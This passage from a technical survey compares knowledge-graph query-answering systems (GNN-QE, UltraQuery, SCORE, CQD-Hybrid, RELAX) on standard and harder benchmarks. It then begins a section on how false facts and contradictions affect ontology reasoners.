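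GNN-QE also estimates how many answers a question has by adding up all scores above 0.5, which gives 2.2 for the drug question. On 2p questions, the estimate was off by an average of 23.6% on FB15k-237 and 38.2% on NELL995, though its training does not use the number of answers.

### Readable steps

The integration is joint because training updates the network using the error on the whole question. The mechanism is hybrid because every intermediate result is a list of named entities with scores. Lu and colleagues likewise group GNN-QE and UltraQuery with the methods that try out named entities for each unknown. They also count GNN-QE among the methods whose computation grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but this doesn't fit the algorithm. A chain of three unknowns needs only three runs of the network, because each run merges all the candidates into one set.

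Zhu and colleagues print some of these lists. One 3p question asks which teams play a sport from an Olympic Games that Greece took part in. GNN-QE proposed six Games that the graph doesn't connect to Greece: the Winter Games of 2010 and the Summer Games of 1920, 1928, 1988, 1992 and 2012. The benchmark counts only the 2010 Games as correct, although Greece competed in all six. Zhu and colleagues attribute such cases to gaps in the graph.

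Another question asks which institutions study the industry of Harland & Wolff, a Belfast shipbuilder. The list of industries from the first step starts with the stored answers, shipbuilding and civil engineering, then continues with video games, media and airlines. A user can see that this step went wrong, which would not be visible with Query2box.

The lists don't show which intermediate entity led to which answer. For the drug question, a user would see that both proteins scored well, but not that d2 depends on p2. QTO's backward pass recovers that link.

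### Hiding links during training

The training questions come from the training graph, so a lookup on that graph answers all of them. Without a countermeasure, the network learns to imitate this lookup. It then reaches an MRR of 1 on the training questions but does badly on validation questions, whose answers depend on links missing from the graph.

Zhu and colleagues therefore use traversal dropout. For each training question, they find the stored facts that a lookup would use and hide each with a probability of 0.25, the setting that did best on validation questions. When assoc(t, p1) is hidden, the network has to reach p1 through other evidence. Hiding every such fact would also be a mistake, because many test questions need only one link that is missing from the graph.

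### What training on questions gains

The table compares GNN-QE with CQD-Beam, using the MRR figures that Zhu and colleagues published in 2022.

| Graph | System | 1p | 2p | 3p | Average of nine shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | CQD-Beam | 0.892 | 0.543 | 0.286 | 0.582 |
| FB15k | GNN-QE | 0.885 | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.728 |
| FB15k-237 | CQD-Beam | 0.467 | 0.116 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| FB15k-237 | GNN-QE | 0.428 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.268 |
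| NELL995 | CQD-Beam | 0.604 | 0.206 | 0.116 | 0.286 |
| NELL995 | GNN-QE | 0.533 | 0.189 | 0.149 | 0.289 |

On all three graphs, GNN-QE is worse than CQD at single links but better at 3p questions, as one would expect if training on questions limits the errors that build up along a path. The likely reason is that GNN-QE's later steps are trained on many sets that contain wrong entities, while CQD's predictor is trained only to start from one known entity.

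Training corrects the early steps less. On chains, the corrections for those steps were very noisy, so Zhu and colleagues discard them and update the network only through the last steps. A wrongly ranked drug therefore never leads to a direct correction of the protein scores. The early steps still change because one network carries out every step, but only through what that network learns elsewhere.

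Against the higher CQD averages that Yin and colleagues list, GNN-QE's lead falls to 0.043 on FB15k and 0.015 on FB15k-237, and it trails by 0.029 on NELL995. QTO later overtook GNN-QE on all three graphs with a frozen predictor and an exact search. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) reports that on harder benchmarks, neural systems, including GNN-QE, still do worse as paths get longer.

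Training on questions also puts the scores of different relations on a common scale, as CQD-A's adapter does. This matters most for "not", which Arakelyan and colleagues say doesn't work properly with a link predictor's unadjusted scores. GNN-QE's average MRR on questions with "not" was 0.386 on FB15k, 0.102 on FB15k-237 and 0.097 on NELL995, compared with 0.148, 0.059 and 0.064 for ConE. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the fuzzy sets. Usually, almost every entity in the graph fails to meet a given condition, and a list of scores can represent such a large set more easily than a short vector can.

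### What it costs

GNN-QE needs example questions to train on, and the full set for FB15k-237 has about 823,000. Trained on 1% of them, it did about as well on questions without "not" as BetaE did with the full set, and better on questions with "not". Zhu and colleagues suggest that BetaE needs more data because it has to learn a representation of every entity.

Memory is a harder limit. A straightforward implementation stores a message on every arrow for each question it processes at the same time. Kharbanda, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *InductWave*, describe NBFNet as too memory-intensive to train easily on large graphs. Their system needs fewer rounds because it gives the network extra information about the structure around each entity. It matches its rivals, including GNN-QE, with half as many rounds and beats them in most cases with three quarters as many.

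They also avoid storing the separate messages, which reduces memory from the order of 2b|E|d to b|V|d + |E|d, where b is the number of questions, d the vector length, and |E| and |V| the numbers of facts and entities. For 32 questions on FB15k-237, with vectors of length 32 and every fact also stored in reverse, that is about 32 million numbers instead of 1.1 billion, ignoring constant factors. This allowed Kharbanda and colleagues to run InductWave on Wiki-KG, which has millions of entities.

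The last limitation is that GNN-QE is tied to the relations in its training graph. It can handle new entities because it stores no vectors for individual entities, but **q**, W_r and **b**_r belong to particular relations. A graph with different relations needs a new model and new training questions.

### UltraQuery: a relation step for any graph

UltraQuery removes this dependence by computing the relation vectors from the graph. Galkin, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning* (2024). UltraQuery takes its relation step from ULTRA, a link predictor that works on graphs it was not trained on, and keeps the product logic of GNN-QE.

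ULTRA first builds a second graph whose points are the relations. It connects two relations in up to four ways, depending on whether they share a head, share a tail, or one ends where the other starts. On the drug graph:

- assoc and linked share a head, the disease t.
- assoc ends at p1, where interacts starts.
- linked ends at p2, where interacts also starts.

One graph network runs over this relation graph, with the question's relation marked, and produces a vector for every relation. A second network then uses these vectors to pass messages between entities, much as in GNN-QE. ULTRA does not use the relations' names, so it would treat the same pattern in a graph about music, with two relations that leave the same entity and lead to the starting points of a third, in the same way. It has 177,000 trainable parameters, covering the four kinds of connection and the weights of the two networks,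 while QTO's link predictor has 30 million for FB15k-237 alone.

ULTRA comes with weights trained on single links. Using them unchanged, as CQD does with ComplEx, works badly after the first step. In training, ULTRA always started from one entity, but the second step of the drug question starts from every entity with a score above zero. Galkin and colleagues tried two remedies. UltraQuery LP keeps the weights frozen and sets all intermediate scores below a threshold, usually 0.8, to zero. In the drug example this would remove p2, which scores 0.7, so d2 would lose its main support. The main version of UltraQuery instead continues training on complex questions from FB15k-237, which took two hours on four graphics cards.

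### Results without further training

Galkin and colleagues then applied UltraQuery, without further training, to 23 sets of questions, 22 of them on graphs other than FB15k-237. The table gives average MRR.

| Test graphs | Best baseline | UltraQuery LP | UltraQuery | UltraQuery LP, with "not" | UltraQuery, with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 topic graphs (art, health, sport and so on) | 0.014 | 0.268 | 0.280 | 0.104 | 0.193 |
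| 9 Freebase graphs that grow after the baseline's training | 0.328 | 0.277 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.139 |
| FB15k, FB15k-237 and NELL995 | 0.468 | 0.322 | 0.411 | 0.150 | 0.240 |

Galkin and colleagues report that UltraQuery beats the best baselines by 50% on average and sets a new record on 15 of the 23 datasets. Much of this gain comes from the topic graphs, where the only baseline was a simple heuristic that ranks entities by whether they have the right kind of incoming edge. On the other 12 datasets, the baselines had trained on the graph or part of it, and they average 0.363 to UltraQuery's 0.337.

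Of those 12, only NELL995 is unrelated to UltraQuery's training graph, FB15k-237. The nine growing graphs come from FB15k-237, which researchers made from the larger FB15k. UltraQuery beat QTO on FB15k (0.764 against 0.740) but lost on NELL995 (0.226 against 0.329). Galkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the many disconnected pieces of NELL995, since messages can't pass between them. UltraQuery also lost on its own training graph (0.242 against 0.335), so part of its deficit doesn't come from transfer to new graphs.

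On the growing graphs, the baseline is a separate GNN-QE model trained for each graph. When GNN-QE had trained on a small graph of 1,084 entities and the test graph was more than six times as large, UltraQuery scored 0.373 and GNN-QE 0.222. When GNN-QE had trained on nearly the whole test graph, GNN-QE scored 0.373 and UltraQuery 0.226. So a user with a large, stable graph and enough computing power still gains by training on it.

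The results on the topic graphs are the best evidence that the relation step transfers. These graphs have new entities and relations, yet the MRR of 0.280 is close to UltraQuery's on FB15k-237, although the questions may differ in difficulty.

### Trained on one graph, frozen on the next

UltraQuery has features of both pre-integration and joint integration. It is trained on whole questions, which makes it joint with respect to logic in general. On a new graph, however, its weights stay frozen when it answers questions, like those of CQD's ComplEx, so it is pre-trained with respect to the facts. The timing of training therefore affects two things that other systems don't separate: whether a model has learned to combine steps, and whether it has learned from the graph at hand.

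When a joint system trains on a graph, a false fact such as interacts(p1, d3) also supplies wrong training answers, as it does for Query2box. When UltraQuery runs on a new graph, the fact is only an arrow in that graph, but it can still lead to wrong answers. UltraQuery recovers almost perfectly the answers that follow from stored facts, so it must usually treat those facts as true, whether or not they are.

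Because UltraQuery and UltraQuery LP start from the same weights, comparing them gives a fairly clean test of what training on questions adds. On the topic graphs, the extra training nearly doubles the MRR on questions with "not" but adds only 0.012 on the others, where Hits@10 falls from 0.409 to 0.380. On NELL995, the frozen UltraQuery LP does better on questions without "not" (0.249 against 0.226). The handling of negation seems to transfer best from training on questions. Training on more graphs made little difference. Averaged over the 20 topic and growing graphs, MRR on questions without "not" was 0.296 after one training graph, 0.308 after two and 0.298 after three.

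### Successors

Later models have mostly changed how a link predictor represents relations. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) extends ULTRA's four kinds of connection to larger patterns and tests the result on 51 graphs. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) casts doubt on how much special designs matter. It turns each fact into a node, so that ordinary graph networks can handle any set of relations. One such network, trained on a single graph from Freebase, matched ULTRA's average MRR of 0.430 on 25 link prediction benchmarks. The two also scored about the same (0.361 and 0.362) on families of graphs that neither had trained on. These tests cover single links, so they don't show how well the ordinary network would work as one step in answering a longer question.

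Language models can use UltraQuery as a tool. In *UltRAG*, Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 translate an English question into a logical query, ran the query with UltraQuery's published weights, and gave the best candidate answers back to GPT-5 to choose from. On GTSQA, a set of questions about a graph from Wikidata, the system reached an F1 score of 89.3, compared with 81.6 for the best earlier method.

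Georgiev and colleagues also ran the same queries with an exact symbolic engine, and UltraQuery's MRR was 18.6% higher on average. Missing facts probably explain little of this gain, because the test graphs always contained the facts needed for the answer. But a language model wrote the queries, and it sometimes picks the wrong relation. An exact engine then returns nothing useful, while UltraQuery can still give the right entity a fairly high score. Soft inference can therefore tolerate wrong relations in a query as well as missing and false facts.

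UltraQuery's time and memory grow in proportion to the size of the graph. One graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory can handle 2.5 million entities and 17 million facts. For all of Wikidata, which has 116 million entities, Georgiev and colleagues first extract a subgraph of up to 30,000 entities near those named in the question.

### SCORE: adding preferences to fuzzy sets

QTO, GNN-QE and UltraQuery all pass one score per entity from step to step, so the same addition can work with all three. SCORE, from November 2026, uses this to handle preferences that logic can't express, such as wanting drugs that act on proteins like a certain one. The user gives a few examples of entities that fit and entities that don't. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines the new score of an entity e as

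new score = σ( logit(v) + w₊ · Δ₊(e) − w₋ · Δ₋(e) ),

where v is the old score and logit(v) = log(v / (1 − v)), the inverse of the sigmoid σ. To get Δ₊, SCORE takes the cosine similarity between the vector of e and that of each good example, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, applies the logit, and averages. Δ₋ does the same for the bad examples. The weights w₊ and w₋ are the only settings to tune.

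Suppose the proteins p1 and p2 score 0.9 and 0.7 after the first step of the drug question, and the user names a third protein as a good example. If its rescaled similarity is 0.3 to p1 and 0.8 to p2, and w₊ is 1, then p1 falls to 0.79 and p2 rises to 0.90. Combining these with the link predictor's scores for the second step, using the product, gives 0.72 for d2 and 0.71 for d1, so a preference about proteins alone has changed the order of the drugs. An earlier method, NQR, could only rerank the final answers and needed hundreds of thousands of training examples.

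SCORE has a modest effect. On FB15k-237, with preferences on any variable and ten examples for each, it raised the share of pairs in which a preferred answer ranks above another correct answer from 53.3% to 58.4%, while the MRR stayed at 20.9%. A cruder method that adds average similarities reached 61.4% but lowered the MRR to 17.9%. SCORE added about a millisecond per question on this graph, and it still helped when 40% of the examples had the wrong label.

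The gains were larger with GNN-QE and UltraQuery than with QTO, possibly because QTO gives stored facts scores at or near 1. A score of 1 has an infinite logit, and a score just below 1 has a logit so large that a preference can hardly change it. But GNN-QE and UltraQuery have no fixed entity vectors, so the similarities presumably have to come from a separate embedding model. Having to train that model first on each new graph would take away part of UltraQuery's advantage.

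## When facts are missing: the systems on the same tests

Most published comparisons of these systems take each system's scores from a different paper, with a different link predictor and different settings. They also count an answer as hard if even one link leading to it is missing. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran seven systems on the same questions and sorted the answers by how many links a system has to predict. A second study then compared several of the same systems with a method that involves no training.

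### One missing link or several

Gregucci and colleagues call an answer partial-inference if the graph is missing some of the links that lead to it, and full-inference if the graph is missing all of them. If several routes lead to an answer, they classify it by the route with the fewest missing links.

In the drug example, d2 is a partial-inference answer because the graph lacks assoc(t, p2) but stores interacts(p2, d2). A system that can use the stored fact has to predict only which proteins are associated with t, so the 2p question is effectively a 1p question. If the graph also lacked interacts(p2, d2), d2 would be a full-inference answer.

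In FB15k-237, for example, one ip question is which actors performed in a film shot in New York City and available on Blu-ray. Kirsten Dunst is an answer through *Spider-Man 2*, with only one of the three links missing. Andy Serkis is an answer through *King Kong*, with all three missing.

The vast majority of answers are like Dunst. The table gives the percentage of test answers that need only one link predicted and the percentage that need every link predicted. The rest fall in between.

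| Shape | FB15k-237, one link | FB15k-237, every link | NELL995, one link | NELL995, every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1 | 1.9 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 3p | 97.2 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 0.1 |
| 2i | 96.0 | 4.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 |
| 3i | 91.6 | 0.2 | 87.4 | 0.5 |
| ip | 96.7 | 0.1 | 96.2 | 0.2 |
| pi | 86.8 | 0.2 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| up | 98.3 | 0.1 | 98.5 | 0.1 |

These shares follow from how the benchmarks hide facts. The test set of FB15k-237 holds about 6.6% of the graph's links, picked at random. If a fraction m of all links is missing at random, and each answer has a single route of two steps, then the share of hard answers that lack both links is

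m² / (1 − (1 − m)²) = m / (2 − m).

For m = 0.066 this gives 3.4%, and the same reasoning gives 0.15% for three steps. The real shares are a little lower, probably because many answers have several routes and only the easiest one counts. If half the links in a graph were missing, the formula would give 33%. Gregucci and colleagues consider the split arbitrary, since the benchmarks took it from tests of single-link prediction. Some relations in real graphs lack far more than 7% of their facts, so full-inference answers are probably much more common in practice than in these tests.

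### What the old averages measured

Because nearly all the answers have one missing link, a system's average is almost the same as its score on answers of that kind. On 2i questions from FB15k-237, QTO has an MRR of 39.7 (both studies multiply the MRR by 100). It scores 40.8 on answers with one missing link and 5.7 on those with two. On 3i questions it scores 54.6 overall and 5.4 on answers with all three links missing. The other systems show much the same pattern. For five of the seven complex shapes on FB15k-237, the system with the best average was not the best on full-inference answers.

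Questions with "or" had the opposite problem and looked harder than they are. GNN-QE scored only 16.2 on 2u questions, compared with 42.8 on single links, although one correct link is enough to answer a 2u question. Gregucci and colleagues traced this to answers that meet only one of the two conditions, and the score rose to 40.7 when they removed those answers. But the removed answers are valid, and the ones that remain meet both conditions, which gives a system two chances to find them. The filtered score therefore covers only an unusual kind of "or" question. The low original score may partly reflect a real difficulty, since an answer that meets one condition has to outrank every entity that the predictor wrongly favours for the other.

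### CQD with a lookup

If most answers need one predicted link, a system should do well on the old benchmarks by predicting single links and looking up the rest. Gregucci and colleagues tested this with CQD-Hybrid. It is CQD-Beam with one change: every stored triple scores 1, and the link predictor's scores for all other triples are rescaled to lie between 0 and 0.9. (They use "hybrid" for solvers that look up stored facts while answering. In the sense of reasoning over named entities, plain CQD is hybrid too.)

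On the drug question, multiplying the predictor's scores by 0.9 gives d2 a score of 0.63 · 1 = 0.63, compared with 0.56 under plain CQD.

CQD-Hybrid beat plain CQD on 13 of 14 combinations of graph and query shape, though both used the same frozen ComplEx model. On nine of the 14, it also beat GNN-QE, UltraQuery, ConE and CLMPT. CLMPT (Conditional Logical Message Passing Transformer), from 2024, starts from existing embeddings and uses a transformer to combine the vectors passed between a question's known and unknown entities. A small change to an older method was enough to match these systems, which suggests that much of the apparent progress on the old benchmarks came from recalling stored facts.

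### Rebuilding the benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues then built harder versions of the two benchmarks, FB15k237+H and NELL995+H. For each query shape, they sampled 10,000 answers for every simpler shape it can reduce to, plus 10,000 full-inference answers. The 3p test, for example, has 10,000 answers with one missing link, 10,000 with two and 10,000 with three. They also limited each starting entity and relation to at most 20% of the answers for a shape. In the old 3i questions on FB15k-237, the United States was a starting entity 30% of the time.

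Scores fell steeply. The table shows the MRR on FB15k-237 and then on FB15k237+H.

| System | 2p | 3p | 2i | 3i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD | 13.2 → 4.4 | 7.8 → 2.4 | 35.0 → 11.3 | 48.5 → 12.8 |
| QTO | 16.6 → 4.9 | 15.6 → 3.7 | 39.7 → 8.7 | 54.6 → 10.1 |
| GNN-QE | 14.7 → 5.2 | 11.8 → 4.0 | 38.3 → 6.0 | 54.1 → 8.8 |
| ConE | 12.8 → 4.6 | 11.0 → 3.9 | 32.6 → 9.1 | 47.3 → 10.3 |

QTO led on most shapes in the old benchmarks, but no system leads on most shapes in the new ones. Gregucci and colleagues also added four-step (4p) and four-condition (4i) questions. The number of conditions is a poor guide to difficulty, because every extra condition rules out some candidates. Even when every link is missing, CQD's score rises from 10.8 on 2i to 11.5 on 3i and 19.8 on 4i.

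The new averages are less balanced than the sampling suggests. On 2p questions, GNN-QE scores 11.8 on answers with one missing link and 4.4 on those with two. An even mix would give 8.1, but the reported average is 5.2, which implies that answers with one missing link carry only about 11% of the weight. The other systems' scores imply roughly the same figure. On 2i questions, these answers carry about 5%.

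The likely cause is that MRR is averaged first over each question's answers and then over questions. One-link answers are so common that a few questions supply all 10,000, whereas the rare full-inference answers come from many more questions. The averages on FB15k237+H are therefore mostly full-inference scores. With an even mix of answer types, QTO would lead on 2i questions with 16.2, followed by CQD with 14.6, GNN-QE with 12.9 and ConE with 12.2. In the reported averages, CQD leads and GNN-QE is last of the four.

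### RELAX: counting paths without training

Brunink and colleagues asked how much of these scores one could get without any learning. Their method, RELAX, loosens a question until the stored facts provide answers, then ranks the answers by counting:

1. Replace the known entities in the question with variables, and count the stored paths that lead to each candidate.
2. If candidates are tied, count the arrows of the question's last relation that point to each of them.
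3. If they are still tied, count all the arrows that point to each of them.

For intersections, the first count is a product with one factor for each condition. Later steps only break ties left by earlier steps.

On the drug question, RELAX replaces the disease t with a variable, so it searches for drugs that interact with a protein associated with any disease. If the graph also recorded that two other diseases are associated with p2, two paths would lead to d2 and one each to d1 and d3. RELAX would so rank d2 first, although the graph doesn't connect d2 to t through assoc.

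This calculation doesn't depend on t, so RELAX gives the same ranking for every disease, apart from the known answers that the evaluation filters out. It ranks entities by how common they are as answers to questions of this form. This is a very weak form of reasoning, and a system that has learned to use the facts about t should beat it easily.

On single links the trained systems score higher than RELAX, though by less than one might expect. On FB15k237+H, RELAX has an MRR of 31.5, while CQD and QTO have 46.7. On longer paths the advantage often disappears. The next table adds a third benchmark, ICEWS18+H, whose test facts are later than its training facts.

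| System | Mechanism | Training | FB15k237+H, 2i | FB15k237+H, 3p | NELL995+H, 2i | NELL995+H, 3p | ICEWS18+H, 2i | ICEWS18+H, 3p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD | hybrid | pre | 11.3 | 2.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| CQD-Hybrid | hybrid | pre | 6.0 | 3.1 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| QTO | hybrid | pre | 8.7 | 3.7 | 14.6 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| GNN-QE | hybrid | joint | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 16.1 | 0.5 |
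| UltraQuery | hybrid | joint, on FB15k-237 only | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| ConE | neural | joint | 9.1 | 3.9 | 21.8 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| CLMPT | neural | existing embeddings, plus layers trained on questions | 10.2 | 4.7 | 22.7 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| RELAX | counting | none | 5.2 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

RELAX ties with ConE and beats CQD, QTO and UltraQuery on 3p questions from FB15k237+H, and it beats GNN-QE and UltraQuery on 2i questions from NELL995+H. It is much weaker on questions that combine a chain with another condition. For example, RELAX scores 3.9 on the pi questions of NELL995+H, while the trained systems all score at least 14.9.

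RELAX has a slight advantage because it counts over the validation facts as well as the training facts, while embeddings normally learn from the training facts alone. It is also held back by a time limit, since Brunink and colleagues stopped any query that ran for more than ten seconds and fell back on the cruder counts. This affected 15.6% of the ip questions on FB15k237+H but none of the 2p or 3p questions. The cruder counts are useful in themselves. On 2p questions from that benchmark, counting paths gives an MRR of 3.2, and breaking the remaining ties by the total number of arrows raises it to 4.0.

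Neither design choice consistently separates the better systems in the table from the worse ones. On 2i questions, CQD (hybrid) leads on FB15k237+H, CLMPT (neural) on NELL995+H, and GNN-QE (hybrid) on ICEWS18+H. The clearest pattern for training is on 3p questions from FB15k237+H, where systems trained on whole questions score between 3.5 and 4.7 and those with a frozen link predictor score between 2.4 and 3.7. On NELL995+H, however, QTO has the best 3p score, and it uses a frozen predictor.

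### Stored facts help with one gap and hurt with two

A third difference, whether a system uses stored facts while answering a question, explains more of the results on intersections. QTO and CQD-Hybrid give these facts a score of 1, and GNN-QE and UltraQuery pass messages along them. Plain CQD, ConE and CLMPT use stored facts only during training. The table splits the 2p and 2i scores on FB15k237+H by the number of missing links.

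| System | Stored facts while answering | 2p, one missing | 2p, both missing | 2i, one missing | 2i, both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTO | yes | 14.4 | 3.8 | 24.4 | 8.0 |
| CQD-Hybrid | yes | 15.1 | 3.5 | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| GNN-QE | yes | 11.8 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 5.4 |
| UltraQuery | yes | 9.5 | 3.9 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| CQD | no | 7.4 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 10.8 |
| ConE | no | 9.9 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| CLMPT | no | 6.8 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 9.7 |

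When one condition of a 2i question is missing from the graph, all four systems that use stored facts beat all three that don't. When both are missing, the order reverses. The reversal is larger on NELL995+H, where CQD, ConE and CLMPT score 17.6 to 21.9 and the other four score 7.3 to 13.5. Plain CQD, which is hybrid and pre-trained, is therefore in the same group as ConE, which is neural and jointly trained.

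CQD and CQD-Hybrid share a link predictor and settings, so the difference in their results comes from how they treat stored facts. To see how it can arise, suppose the question is which drugs interact with both p1 and p2, and the graph has two more drugs, x and y. Drug x interacts with both proteins, but the graph stores neither fact, and the predictor rates them at 0.7 and 0.8. Drug y interacts only with p1. The graph stores that fact, and the predictor rates it at 0.9. The predictor rates the false claim interacts(p2, y) at 0.55.

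| Drug | CQD | CQD-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| x (correct) | 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.63 · 0.72 = 0.45 |
| y (wrong) | 0.9 · 0.55 = 0.50 | 1 · 0.495 = 0.50 |

Giving the stored fact a score of 1 raises y above x. The same bonus helps when the correct answer has the stored link. A user who doesn't know how complete a graph is can't tell in advance which case applies.

On 2p questions with both links missing, the seven systems score between 3.5 and 5.1, and using stored facts makes little difference. For comparison, RELAX averages 4.0 on all the 2p questions in this benchmark.

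### Facts that come later

In FB15k237+H and NELL995+H, the hidden links are still a random sample. Real graphs grow over time, so Gregucci and colleagues also built ICEWS18+H from a dataset of political events, such as statements and consultations. They sorted the events by date and used the first 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. They kept only the earliest date for each repeated event, so no test fact repeats a training fact.

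Strictly speaking, this tests forecasting rather than the recovery of missing facts, because the events haven't happened yet. It is also harder, with CQD's MRR on single links at 16.6, compared with 46.7 on FB15k237+H and 60.4 on NELL995+H. On 3p questions, no system exceeds 1.5.

The most striking result is on 2i questions, where GNN-QE scores 16.1 and ConE only 1.2. Several things suggest that reasoning in vector space is not the cause. CLMPT, which also reasons in vector space, scores 12.0. ConE scores only 3.5 on single links, below RELAX's 6.1, so it had barely learned the graph before any reasoning began. Gregucci and colleagues also reused ConE's settings from NELL995 on this graph, while they tried several settings for GNN-QE, CLMPT and CQD's link predictor.

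GNN-QE's 16.1 also comes almost entirely from the easier answers. It scores 30.0 on answers with one missing link and 2.4 on those with two. The one-link answers carry about half the weight in this average, compared with about 5% on FB15k237+H. This difference may explain much of GNN-QE's rise from near the bottom of one 2i column to the top of another. CQD again scores highest of the seven on answers with both links missing, at 4.3.

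### Different answers, and what combining them could gain

Systems with similar scores can give different answers. Brunink and colleagues compared the top-ranked entities of RELAX with those of UltraQuery, ConE and QTO using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entities in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On single links from FB15k237+H and NELL995+H, the similarity reached 60% to 80% for long lists. It was much lower for shapes such as 2i, 3p and pi, and lower still on ICEWS18+H.

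They then measured how much combining the methods could improve the rankings. For each question, an oracle that knows the correct answers picks whichever of two rankings has the higher MRR. The table gives the results for QTO and RELAX.

| Benchmark and shape | QTO | RELAX | Best of the two for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237+H, 2p | 5.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| FB15k237+H, 3p | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
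| NELL995+H, 2i | 15.6 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| ICEWS18+H, 3i | 22.5 | 1.0 | 22.7 |

Brunink and colleagues conclude that the two approaches capture complementary signals. The low overlap supports this, but the oracle result, which they describe as an upper bound, is weaker evidence. The oracle can never score below the better of its two inputs, and it gains whenever their errors differ, even by chance. Two training runs of the same model would also show some gain, and the study has no such control.

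A working system would have to choose without seeing the answers. One of their suggestions is to use RELAX when its counts clearly separate the candidates and a trained model when many candidates are tied. Another is to average the two rankings with learned weights.

### What differs besides the design

The side-by-side scores come closer to a fair test than figures from separate papers, but the systems still differ in several ways at once:

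- **Link predictor.** CQD, CQD-Hybrid and QTO share one ComplEx model, which predicts single links better than GNN-QE and ConE do. Such differences multiply along a path, so a better score on a chain may say little about how a system reasons.
- **Training data.** GNN-QE and ConE learned from the original training questions, which Gregucci and colleagues left unchanged for the first two benchmarks. UltraQuery had not trained on the other two graphs.
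- **Settings.** CQD kept the beam widths that had worked best on the old benchmarks, which were 8 entities for 3p questions on FB15k-237 and only 2 on NELL995. A beam this narrow matters little when most links are in the graph, but it may lose many answers when several must be predicted. QTO, which searches exhaustively with the same link predictor, scores 8.0 to CQD's 4.2 on 3p questions from NELL995+H.

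Only the comparison of CQD with CQD-Hybrid isolates a single change, and that change concerns stored facts. The comparison of CQD-Beam with CQD-CO on the older benchmarks, where nearly all answers need one link, is still the closest to a controlled test of hybrid against neural mechanisms. The comparison of UltraQuery LP with UltraQuery is still the closest for pre-training against joint training. Neither study ran CQD-CO or UltraQuery LP on the harder questions.

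The tests also leave out most systems that learn or apply rules, including neural theorem provers, Neural LP, DRUM and pLogicNet. Researchers usually evaluate those on predicting single links. *A Comparative Analysis of Neurosymbolic Methods for Link Prediction* (Delplanque, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on that task. The same division appears in *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Manhaeve, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), whose overview of 26 systems includes the Neural Theorem Prover, its greedy version, Neural LP and TensorLog, but not CQD, QTO, GNN-QE or Query2box.

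Manhaeve and colleagues complain that researchers often test a new system on a benchmark designed to show its advantages, or on old and familiar datasets. They add that studies of the same graph often mine rules with different programs, which can produce very different rules. Two systems can therefore be given the same facts and test questions but reason with different rules.

Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, found a similar lack of shared tests among 63 systems, which were tested on 83 datasets. Forty of the studies reported Hits@k and 31 the MRR, although neither measure checks the reasoning behind an answer, as the Thomas Aquinas question showed. Loesch and colleagues add that differences in data splits, negative examples, filtering and time limits make results hard to compare even on the same dataset.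 Their list of systems is incomplete because one reviewer screened the titles and abstracts, and did so only for the first results of each search.

Loesch and colleagues classify systems by a scheme from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which wouldn't settle the question of hybrid against neural either. They place Query2box, CLMPT and UltraQuery in the same type, neural architectures with embedded symbolic reasoning, although UltraQuery is hybrid and Query2box is neural.

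## When stored facts are false: EBR and tests with injected errors

The benchmarks in the previous section test only how systems handle missing facts. Far fewer researchers have tested systems on false facts, which requires injecting some or using a graph that already contains them. The researchers who built EBR (Embedding-Based Reasoner), a system for ontologies, tested it on both missing and false facts.

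### Why one contradiction stops a reasoner

Description logics are the formal languages on which OWL, the standard language for web ontologies, is based. Their statements, called axioms, describe classes, relations and individuals. C ⊑ D means that every C is a D, and C(a) means that a is a C. C ⊓ D is the class of things that are both C and D, and ⊥ is the class with no members. Disease ⊓ Drug ⊑ ⊥ therefore means that nothing is both a disease and a drug.

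A model of a set of axioms is a possible state of the world in which all of them are true. A statement follows from the axioms if it is true in every model. This definition stops being useful when the axioms contradict one another. Suppose the ontology for the drug graph contains Disease(t), the axiom that nothing is both a disease and a drug, and the axiom that whatever a protein interacts with is a drug. If someone enters the false fact interacts(p1, t), then t is both a disease and a drug, and the axioms have no model. Every statement then follows, because there is no model in which it is false, so the axioms imply both that d1 treats the disease and that it doesn't. Most reasoners therefore report the inconsistency and stop.

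One bad triple about t therefore stops the reasoner from answering questions about any other disease or drug. The false fact interacts(p1, d3) contradicts nothing, so the reasoner still lists d3 as an answer.

A contradiction doesn't always mean a fact is false. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs et al., 2025) notes that DBpedia gives both Virginia and British America as George Washington's birthplace. Both are right, because Virginia was a British colony at the time. They conflict only if the ontology limits each person to one birthplace and treats the two as different places.

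One symbolic remedy is to reason with a consistent part of the ontology. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Embedding-based Approach to Inconsistency-tolerant Reasoning with Inconsistent Ontologies*, take four axioms from the ontology OpenCyc:

- Monument is an artifactual feature type.
- Monument is an existing stuff type.
- Every artifactual feature type is an existing object type.
- Nothing is both an existing object type and an existing stuff type.

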